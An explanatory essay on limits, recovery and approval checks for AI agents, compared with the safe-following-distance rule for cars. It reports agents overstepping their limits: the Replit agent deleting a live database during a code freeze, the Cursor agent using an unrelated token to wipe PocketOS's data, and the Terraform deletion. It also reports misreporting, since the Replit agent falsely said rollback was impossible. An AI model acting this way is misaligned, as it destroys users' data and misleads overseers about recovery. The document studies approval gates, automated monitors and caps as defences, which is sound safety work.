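Companies that lost live data to an agent have published accounts of the aftermath. The best-known account is from SaaStr, which runs a community for software companies. In July 2025 its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit when the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executive records and nearly as many company profiles. The agent did this during a freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing, with eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count.

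The agent then falsely reported that rollback was impossible. SaaStr recovered its data, although its account gives no recovery time. A user who had believed the agent might have given up. The agent had been working directly on the live database, without the limit of a separate one for development. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" (SFist, 2025), and the company announced that it would separate the development and live databases.

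In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. He was setting up another website with the coding agent Claude Code and Terraform, according to his article *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026). Terraform builds and removes cloud systems using a file that lists what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform started building everything again.

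Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also gave it an archive from his old computer, which contained the original file. The agent replaced the current file with the original and used Terraform to destroy everything on the list. This deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the database, found a backup that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. The last backup he knew of was made at 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m. If AWS restored that backup, up to 21 hours of coursework could be missing, although Grigorev describes the database as fully restored.

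Grigorev had not turned on deletion protection, and he had no backup that was safe from the command that deleted the database. An approval gate might not have helped, because the agent announced that it would use the destroy command, and Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

The third company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an agent that was working in a test environment on 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions. A single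 command removed the live database and its visible backups in nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway kept other backups elsewhere in case of disaster. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, both chief executives say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch. That was on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. By then, the rental firms had been working for a day from an old backup and bookings put together by hand. Restoring Friday's database would erase that work unless someone merged the two versions, as in the file experiment.

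Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and writes that the customer has all its data back. He does not explain how anyone combined the two versions. He identifies two missing limits. The token gave access to the whole account when a narrower one was available, and the command took effect at once. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent's command bypassed this delay. Railway has since added the delay to the command.

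Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer used the same command on the wrong volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asks whether any backup survives, and a Railway employee replies that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Within two weeks, Railway had reversed the PocketOS deletion. The thread does not mention an AI agent, and it is unclear whether anyone checked the disaster backups for this customer.

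SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS all recovered their data, but none of them could have counted on it beforehand. Grigorev and Crane could not see the backups they depended on and needed staff at another company to restore them. Neither deletion was restorable by Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, even though the data was recovered.

### Effects outside the company's systems

All three agents deleted data, which is relatively easy to restore because a copy is as good as the original. Other effects have no copy to restore from.

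Disclosure is the clearest case. If an agent emails a salary list to the wrong person, nobody can make the recipient forget the figures, so the message is R4 even if someone can delete the stored copy. Waghmare and Sufi are more lenient about a change that happens to trigger a notification. They class it by whether someone can reverse the change itself, so a calendar entry titled "Redundancy meeting" might count as restorable even though everyone invited has already read it. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

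The payer can ask another company to return a payment but usually cannot take the money back, and the recipient may have spent it or shipped goods in return. Even a full refund is a second transaction, which may carry fees and does not cover a bill that went unpaid in the meantime. A payment is therefore compensable at best, and only while the recipient is willing and able to return the money.

Physical effects are even harder to undo. Ding and colleagues write that "physical state has no undo", citing a robot that knocks over a glass. Someone can mop up the water and buy another glass, but that compensates for the accident without undoing it. Software agents also have physical effects when they order medicine, unlock a door or dispatch a van. The pharmacy agent had only moved records in a database, but its action had a physical effect because customers missed a dose.

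Delaying the effect helps in some of these cases. An email held for ten minutes can be cancelled until it is sent, as can a scheduled payment. Railway's 48-hour window works this way and would have been ample for PocketOS, which contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. It would not cover a deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday that nobody noticed until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. Delay is also useless for urgent actions, such as warning customers about a recalled product.

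### Data that would show how often recovery succeeds

Even in a random sample, three recoveries out of three would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. These cases were not a random sample. Crane's post had millions of views, which may have helped him reach Railway's chief executive, and a small company that loses everything may never write about it. Public catalogues have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records the deletion and the agent's false claim about rollback, but a list of reported incidents leaves out the unreported ones, whether the data was recovered or permanently lost.

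Hosting companies could best fill this gap, because customers ask them for help whether or not the case becomes famous. For every request to restore data after an agent's mistake, they could record how long the customer took to notice, how long the recovery took, how much data came back and how much later work the recovery erased. They would have to include failed recoveries and publish the totals. A few hundred cases would give a far better estimate than anything available now.

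Companies can also run drills. Since the deletion, Grigorev's system builds a new database from the latest backup every night and checks that it can read the data. As with the sensor tests, about 300 successes in a row would put the failure rate of these restores below 1%. But his old backups could have passed this test every night until 26 February and then disappeared along with the database. In a better drill, engineers would copy the whole system, including its backups, give an agent the same permissions in the copy as it has in the live system, and have it delete everything it can. They would then try to recover using whatever was left. They could also add some new records before the recovery and count how many survived.

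Drills cannot measure what happens outside the company, so evidence about payments and disclosures has to come from real mistakes. The 80% recovery rate in the refund formula was an assumption. A company that tracked its mistaken payments could replace it with its own figure and see how quickly the share it recovers falls between the first hour and the first month.

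## What a strict limit costs

A company that cannot count on undoing an agent's mistakes has to prevent more of them, usually by slowing the agent down or making it wait for approval. Drivers under a strict limit similarly lose time and take up more road space. Le Vine and colleagues calculated how much traffic a motorway lane could carry if every car obeyed the clear-distance rule.

### Three lanes for the traffic of one

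They modelled a lane of identical automated cars travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a dry road. Each car was 5.8 metres long and had a reaction time of 0.4 seconds. To allow for variation in braking, they drew 10 million random braking rates, averaging 8.6 m/s², and worked out the gap that would keep the chance of a collision below a chosen level.

That is the chance per emergency, not per trip. An emergency means the car ahead brakes as hard as it can (narrow reading) or reveals a stationary object (strict reading).

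| Accepted crash risk per emergency | Gap, narrow reading | Cars per lane per hour | Gap, strict reading | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 s | 4,108 | 2.44 s | 1,367 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.62 s | 4,426 | 2.38 s | 1,399 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.54 s | 4,953 | 2.31 s | 1,437 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.40 s | 6,153 | 2.21 s | 1,501 |

At a risk of one in a million, the strict reading needs three lanes to carry the traffic that one lane carries under the narrow reading. Under the narrow reading, the two cars' braking distances largely cancel, so the gap between them only has to cover the follower's reaction time and the chance that its brakes are weaker than the lead car's. The braking distances don't cancel under the strict reading, and braking takes up about 2 of the gap's 2.44 seconds. Accepting more risk hardly shortens this gap, so the choice of reading matters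 far more than the choice of risk level.

The one-in-a-million figures are less reliable than they look. The spread of braking rates comes from 34 emergency stops by one model of car, far too few to estimate the worst stop in a million with much confidence. The analysis also leaves out sensor errors, lorries, merging traffic and human drivers.

It also assumes that passengers will accept the hardest braking the car can manage. If the following car plans to brake at a gentler 5.0 m/s², the narrow reading allows 1,893 cars an hour, and by the same arithmetic the strict reading allows about 970. If passengers wanted braking as gentle as a high-speed train's, even the narrow reading would allow only 132 cars an hour, or one every 27 seconds.

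It is uncertain whether a road would carry less traffic under the strict reading than it does now with human drivers. In one standard model, human capacity at 70 mph is 1,400 cars per lane per hour, and in another it is 2,470. In the first model, human drivers reach a maximum of 2,400 by slowing to 53 mph. Under the strict reading, a lane of cars with average brakes could carry about 2,300 per hour, but only at 22 mph.

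Other modelling suggests that cautious cars could slow traffic. *Automated cars* (Le Vine, Liu and colleagues, 2016) compared cars that obey the rule at traffic lights with a standard model of human drivers, and found a 25% decrease in its baseline scenario. The RAC Foundation's *Traffic flow could initially be worse with autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes British government modelling in which congestion might worsen until automated cars made up more than half of the fleet, because they would drive defensively among human drivers.

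### Who pays for a longer gap

With the strict gap, the passengers of a single car arrive only 1.75 seconds later than they would with the narrow one. The delay mainly affects the drivers behind them, who queue when the lane fills up. Le Vine and colleagues point out that following closely eases congestion for the traffic behind, while the follower takes on the risk of a crash and the liability for it.

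A manufacturer therefore has good reason to choose long gaps, since they prevent lawsuits and its customers hardly notice them. A road authority might prefer shorter gaps, because otherwise it could have to build another lane. But this conflict arises only on busy roads. When fewer than about 1,300 cars an hour use a lane, all of them can keep the strict gap at 70 mph without delaying anyone. A car could keep the strict gap at night and a shorter one at rush hour, if the law allowed it.

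### What to make of drivers who break the rule

Human drivers often break even the narrow reading. Le Vine and colleagues used video that recorded the position of each car on US 101, a Californian freeway, every tenth of a second for 45 minutes one morning in June 2005. They assumed that a car and the one ahead could both brake at 8.6 m/s². Drivers were too close 1.5% of the time if their reaction time was half a second, 14% if it was one second, which is about average, and 49% if it was 1.75 seconds. Compliance with the strict reading must have been worse, since it requires a longer gap.

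Data from one congested road in 2005 are limited evidence about drivers today. Still, drivers were too close 0.2% of the time even assuming they reacted instantly, which no driver can do.

One could infer that the rule is too strict, since competent people ignore it every day and mostly arrive safely, or that ordinary driving is less safe than it should be. In data from 5.4 million American trips, only about one trip in a thousand included braking harder than 9.1 m/s². This helps explain why drivers who ignore the rule mostly avoid crashing, and it means a driver can follow too closely for years without discovering that the gap is too short.

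Suppose a fleet's cars make 10 million trips a day and meet one such emergency in every thousand trips. With gaps that leave a 1-in-100 risk of collision in each emergency, the fleet would have 100 collisions a day. Lengthening the gaps to cut that risk to one in a million would reduce this to one collision every 100 days. The shorter gaps would raise the lane's capacity by 21%, which seems too small a gain to justify the extra collisions.

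The narrow reading is not too demanding for automated cars. They react quickly enough to obey it while the road still carries a reasonable amount of traffic, and human driving habits are a bad reason to let them follow more closely. The case for the strict reading is much weaker on a crowded motorway, where it could cut capacity by two-thirds to guard against objects that are probably rare.

By one estimate, drivers on unlit roads would have to keep to about 20 mph to avoid a pedestrian in dark clothes. At that speed, a 10-mile journey takes 30 minutes, compared with 11 at 55 mph. Few people would accept this delay, although pedestrians at risk of being hit might. The delay comes from the limited reach of headlamps and human eyes, and better sensors could remove much of it. If an automated car could reliably detect that pedestrian at 60 metres, then with a 0.4-second reaction time and wet-road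 braking of 6.5 m/s², it could obey the rule at up to 57 mph.

### Seven hundred approvals to stop seven actions

Approval gates also delay many harmless actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it needs no permission. The other 720 would each have had to wait for a person's approval. OpenAI now has a second AI agent review them instead, and it approved 713. Of the seven it rejected, Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about three.

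In an experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that pace, 720 approvals take 95 minutes, or nearly 14 minutes for each of the seven rejected actions. That time would be well worth spending if one of the seven would have deleted a live database. The agent would lose much more time waiting, 60 hours in total, if the person took five minutes to notice each request.

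People respond to strict limits by turning off the approval checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with the word "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent's actions to be approved automatically.

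### Approving without checking

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who use agents to develop software. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time.

In practice, people seem to review agents' requests carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99%. Better evidence comes from 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

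Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had an interest in this result because it was about to make the check the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. But even if developers working on their own projects were three times as vigilant, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so requiring approval five times can be safer than requiring it three hundred times. The decline in reviewers' catch rate from 17% to 5% supports this. But even fresh reviewers missed five out of six dangerous commands, which suggests that asking less often is not enough.

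Yan's results support the same conclusion. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
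| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 60% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 120 s | 54% |
| The user's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 129 s | 40% |

People who set their own rules saw fewer approval prompts than those who approved every action, but they let through more actions they hadn't requested. They had mostly chosen "ask me", and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Fatigue cannot explain these approvals, because eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone.

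These participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers. The tasks were different, but one likely reason is that Yan's requests described each action in plain language, while a coding agent typically shows a command. In 31 of the file problems, the request did not describe what the command would do.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

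This is a fair argument against universal approval, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Watching also helps only when there is time to react, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database in nine seconds.

People seem to pay attention to plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Separately, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Asking for approval once at the planning stage may therefore get more careful review than asking dozens of times later, although it wouldn't catch anything the agent did outside the plan.

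### Few actions are irreversible, for now

The burden would shrink greatly if only irreversible actions needed approval. Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would stop for approval about four times. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21% of the tools are irreversible, but agents spend most of their time reading and editing files and seldom use the irreversible ones, so the two figures are compatible.

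The 0.8% figure probably underestimates the share of actions a careful company would want to check. Anthropic's own model classified the actions one at a time, without access to the customer's wider system, so the classifications could not take into account whether a backup existed or whether a colleague had already used the changed file. About half of the actions were also in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

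The share may also rise. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates usage from downloads of public agent tools. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

### When a check is worth its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American court held that people have a duty to take a precaution when it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. If reviewing an action costs *c*, an unreviewed action causes expected harm *h*, and errors spread through other unreviewed actions at a rate β, the best share to leave unreviewed is

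*a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*)

when this lies between 0 and 1. If *h* is a third of *c* and β is 1.28, the answer is 78%. But the formula treats all actions as equally risky and assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake, which the evidence on approvals contradicts.

Suppose a review takes 8 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, or 13 cents, and one action in 10,000 would cause $5,000 of damage. The expected harm is 50 cents per action, so a perfect reviewer is well worth paying for. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions prevents only 7 cents of harm per action, which is less than the review costs. If one action in 1,000 were that dangerous, even a reviewer who caught 5% would save 25 cents per action. Poor reviewers can therefore pay for themselves if they review only the riskiest actions, but usually not if they review every action.

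A check often protects someone other than the person who spends time on it. A developer who turns off approvals saves an hour and a half, but the customers whose records the agent deletes had no say in that decision. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set *h* too low, much as a driver who follows closely ignores the passengers in the car ahead.

Automated checks make the trade-off easier to measure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of its check at two levels of strictness. The strict setting blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones, while the lenient setting blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were harmful, the strict setting would stop about one more harmful action than the lenient one, but it would also block about 800 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile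 depends on how much damage the additional harmful action would do and how easily the agent recovers from a block. The rates for harmful actions come from only 52 examples, so the actual trade-off could be considerably better or worse.

A company could settle whether a strict limit is worthwhile for its own agents by randomly assigning live tasks to different levels of strictness and planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in each. It would record how many imitations got through, how long people spent reviewing, how much legitimate work stalled and how much harm real mistakes did, including to customers. The missing figure for cars is how often a vehicle ahead moves aside at motorway speed and reveals a stationary object. If that happened once in a billion miles, the strict following distance would be hard to justify at rush hour, but if it happened once in a million miles, a large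 fleet would meet such an object every day.

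## Can the limit be specified and verified for hazards nobody can observe?

Researchers can count how often a vehicle ahead moves aside and uncovers a stationary object, because they know what to look for. For other hazards, they have nothing to count until somebody is hurt. The table sorts these hazards by why nobody can observe them beforehand.

| Hazard | Can a designer write a limit? | Can anyone check it before release? | Can anyone monitor it in use? |
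| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden, but of a known kind (a child behind a van, a private spreadsheet that depends on a shared file) | Yes, with an assumed speed or dependency | Yes, if the assumption holds | Only once it appears |
| Known but unmeasured (ice, the time a mistake goes unnoticed) | Yes, with a cautious value | Yes, for that value | Partly, from indirect signs |
| Of a kind nobody listed | Only as a cap on total harm | Only statistically | Only after the first case |
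| Placed by an adversary | Yes, if it holds whatever the adversary does | By attacking it, not by random trials | Partly, since the adversary will try to avoid the monitor |
| Delayed until nobody can undo the action | Yes, as a longer wait or a ban | Only if the test lasts long enough | Not in time |

A limit that allows for ice is easy to write, but obeying it all year would make driving much slower. With 30 metres visible and a 1-second reaction time, the clear-distance formula allows 51 km/h on a wet road but only about 25 km/h if the car can brake at just 1 m/s². A car can estimate grip from how its wheels slip, but that estimate applies to the road it has just crossed, not the patch ahead.

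Average failure rates are misleading when there is an adversary. About 5% of the recorded attacks that Waghmare and Sufi replayed succeeded. An attacker who could keep trying new attacks, each with a 5% chance of success, would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within 14 attempts.

A limit on consequences can reduce the harm from hazards that nobody listed, because setting one doesn't require a list of causes. Nobody at Knight Capital had planned for the return of code it had stopped using in 2003, but a working $2 million limit on positions would have prevented most of the loss.

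### What a proof of the safe-distance rule covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a rule or program has a stated property, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff applied it to the safe-distance rule in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The treaty requires drivers to stay far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but it doesn't specify a distance, so a computer cannot check compliance from the text alone.

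Their model has two vehicles in a lane, each with a position, a speed and a maximum braking rate. Both start braking as hard as they can at the same moment and continue until they stop. A collision occurs if the front of the follower ever reaches the back of the leader. From these definitions, they proved which gaps are safe:

- *v*(follower)²/2*a*(follower) is always enough. This is the strict reading with no reaction time.
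- *v*(follower)²/2*a*(follower) − *v*(leader)²/2*a*(leader) is usually enough. This is the narrow reading.
- (*v*(follower) − *v*(leader))²/2(*a*(follower) − *a*(leader)) replaces the narrow formula when the follower is faster, brakes harder and would stop sooner, unless the gap already satisfies the strict formula.

The last case is easy to overlook. Suppose a car at 108 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² comes up behind a lorry at 72 km/h that can brake at only 4 m/s². The narrow formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 metres, but the car needs 12.5. A program that compared only the stopping points would approve a gap of 10 metres, because the car's calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's, yet the car would hit the lorry after 1.4 seconds, while both were still moving.

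Rizaldi and colleagues turned the formulas into a checker and proved that, within the model, it approves every safe gap and no unsafe one. But the model assumes an instant reaction, so it allows two identical cars at 100 km/h to drive one metre apart. With a 1-second reaction time, they would need 28 metres. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a language model, includes a reaction time in its version of the German safe-distance rule. Rizaldi's checker also needs each vehicle's speed and maximum braking, and it considers only the vehicle directly ahead.

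A second version of the checker accepts ranges instead of exact measurements. It still never approves an unsafe gap if the true values lie within those ranges, but it may reject a safe one. Rizaldi and colleagues ran both versions on 3.9 million data points from the US 101 recordings that Le Vine and colleagues also used. The exact version approved 99.74% of them, while the range version approved 99.05% with the smallest measurement error they tried and 90.92% with an error 16 times as large. This is a sensible way to handle a poor sensor if the car has a reliable estimate of its measurement error, because greater uncertainty makes the limit stricter.

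Proofs of this kind are conditional. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states a lemma for the RSS model that the proper response avoids a collision if it begins while a given condition holds. With such a lemma, a complicated driving program can control the car without being verified, as long as a simple, verified program takes over as soon as the condition fails.

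Someone still has to check that the real road matches the model. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes researchers who automatically generated programs from their verified models to monitor this. A monitor can compare the leader's actual braking with the assumed maximum, but it has nothing to compare when the hazard is out of sight.

### Proofs about hidden traffic

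Set-based prediction extends this kind of proof to road users the car cannot see, by keeping the car out of every position they could reach under stated assumptions. The contingency planner's "prepare" test works this way. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes an early version that used a map and the edge of the sensors' view.

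Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, place a "phantom" road user wherever a lane or footpath crosses the edge of what the car can see and could affect the car. A phantom vehicle may have any speed the assumptions allow. At one simulated city junction, the program created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles. The car may enter the junction only if its planned path avoids every area the phantoms could occupy.

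The assumptions come partly from physics and partly from traffic law. In March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a test car on public roads near Munich and recorded how often detected road users violated the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of detections that broke it |
| --- | --- |
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles stay within 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% |
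| Cyclists stay below 12 m/s | 0.27% |
| Pedestrians stay below 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Cyclists stay on mapped lanes | 31.07% |

Most of these were measurement errors or gaps in the map, though some people broke the assumptions. The pedestrian figures are the most worrying because a child running at 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) exceeds the assumed maximum speed.

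When a visible road user breaks an assumption, the program relaxes or drops it for that person and predicts a larger area where they could be. (CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the same researchers' prediction tool, does the same.) This is good monitoring, but it can't help with a child who starts running while still behind the van. The road tests did not cover that case because the program assumed an unobstructed rectangular view. The researchers also planned the car's movements afterwards from recordings, since they did not yet have permission to let the planner drive.

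More recent methods are faster or less cautious, but their guarantees are still conditional. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a filter that changes a robot's commands as little as possible while keeping an escape manoeuvre available. Kim, Park and colleagues prove that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle that stays within a known speed limit. The proof assumes that the filter checks every moment of the escape, but the program checks only a sample. The proof also assumes that the robot still has an escape available each time it updates its picture of the hidden areas.

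In the most crowded simulations, one type of robot finished without a collision or controller failure in 86% of trials, and another type did so in 70%. These were the best results among the methods with strict constraints, but they are far below what "provably safe" suggests. A version with a relaxed constraint did better in the denser trials with the second type of robot, but the proof does not cover that version.

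A car can also rule out some possible hidden road users by remembering what it saw earlier. If a stretch of road was empty a second ago, a vehicle that would have had to cross it cannot be behind the van now. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, found that remembering 20 past frames instead of one removed 18% of the possible hidden road users across eight recorded scenes. They then searched each scene for a hidden vehicle that would hit the car on its planned course. In six scenes they found one, but the car could still have avoided it each time. In the other two they found none, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists, because the search tried only a limited number of paths.

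All these methods rely on the software detecting everything in its line of sight. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a narrow strip of the visible area as hidden too, to allow for perception errors. That would help when the edge of the visible area is unclear, but not when the software fails to recognise an object in plain view.

### Three million trials without a failure

Testing can cover hazards that nobody has put into a model. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

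*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses an exact version of this bound that allows for failures, under which a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

Software has an advantage because many copies of an agent can be tested at once. If each task takes five minutes, 1,000 copies could complete three million tasks in ten and a half days. But the formula requires independent trials, and trials of the same agent in similar test environments are far from independent. Suppose the three million tasks come from only 300 test set-ups, each used 10,000 times. If failures depend mainly on the set-up, the evidence is closer to 300 trials than three million, and the bound is closer to 1% than one in a million.

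Rare hazards often have a shared cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a dangerous task has two steps and a single hidden factor decides whether both succeed. Suppose each step succeeds 1% of the time in separate tests. If the steps were independent, both would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, but with the shared factor, both succeed once in 100. A leaked administrator password could have this effect, since it might open every system the agent tries.

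The hazards also change, and a new model, new tools or different users can make earlier trials irrelevant. If a company updates its agent every month and the agent does 100,000 tasks a month, a month without failures shows only that this version fails less than about three times in 100,000. *agent-risk* (2026) offers a way to assess such changes, but one of its proofs also assumes that episodes are independent.

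Delayed harm causes a different problem, because testers may record a failed trial as a success. If a leak of personal data comes to light only after a year, testers will miss it in a month of testing, however many trials they run.

### Estimating the chance of an unlisted failure

A developer can estimate how often new kinds of failure will occur without knowing what they will be. The method comes from ecology, where finding many species only once suggests that others remain to be found. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 animals and 12 species have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly 12 in 1,000.

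*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to AI agents, with kinds of failure in place of species. The method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. Checking the simpler estimate this way would make it unreliable, because a developer who looks often enough will eventually see a low number by luck. On records of real coding sessions, the new bound was also tighter than the standard ones.

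This is better than having no estimate, but the sessions must be independent and must come from the tasks the agent will face after release, or differ from them in a known way. Li and colleagues note that without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee a useful bound before seeing the data, because there could be very many rare failures. Someone also has to recognise each failure from the session record, which excludes most delayed harm.

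The bound covers the probability of a failure but not its severity. If the bound is 0.1% and an agent runs 100,000 sessions a month, up to about 100 of those sessions could contain a failure that testing never found. Those failures might be misspelt file names or deleted databases, so a company also needs a cap on harm.

### How ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios

Carmakers face the same problem under ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The standard separates hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they don't. Developers look for the unknown ones through analysis and testing, deal with those they find, and then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

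*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the steps. The developer sets acceptance criteria for the residual risk and plans tests to show that the system meets them. The results must show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the criteria too. After release, the developer has to monitor the vehicles, partly to check whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate.

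The standard requires developers to estimate the total effect of unknown hazards, but it does not make those hazards observable. Making that estimate again requires counting crashes. In the earlier figures, human drivers had 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. If the developer limited serious crashes from unknown scenarios to a hundredth of the human rate, the fleet would need 1.4 billion miles without one. Simulation can supply those miles, but only for scenarios that a person or program has generated.

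The standard also leaves open what level of risk is acceptable. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), one common criterion is that the system should be no riskier than a competent human driver. Graubohm and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there had not yet been enough public debate to agree on criteria for automated driving.

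The standard leads to specific limits for hazards that developers can describe. *When and How Severely* (2026) pairs a maximum level of sensor noise for each driving scenario with a cap on the share of severe errors. A single noise limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios studied. A scenario that nobody has described has no comparable limits, because there is no noise level to measure.

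### Does physics make roads different?

One argument against applying the clear-distance rule to software is that physics limits how fast a hidden object can enter a car's path. Even a running child needs about a third of a second to reach it from one metre away. A crash also harms only the people nearby, whereas a software command can reach a million people about as quickly as ten, and an agent can trigger it from anywhere with a network connection.

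The argument is partly right, but it overstates the role of physics. Koschi and Althoff set the highest physically plausible speed for a vehicle at 70 m/s, or 252 km/h. A car that takes four seconds to cross a junction would need a clear view of 280 metres of empty road to be safe from a vehicle at that speed. Assuming that nobody exceeds a 50 km/h limit by more than a fifth reduces the distance to 67 metres. Few city junctions offer a view of 280 metres, so the usable limit depends on traffic law and on drivers mostly obeying it.

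Designers of software agents can create their own bounds, and the best is probably a spending cap. If the bank refuses any payment that would take the agent's total above $1,000, the agent cannot lose more than that through payments, whether the cause is a bug, a misread policy or a thief. The cap is more certain than any assumption about how fast a child runs, because the company chooses the number. It doesn't prevent harm that costs no money at the time, such as sharing a customer's address.

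Delayed commitment, such as holding every outgoing email for ten minutes, gives software something like distance, because a mistake can't do harm until the delay ends. Like Railway's 48-hour window, it fails when a mistake takes longer than the delay to detect.

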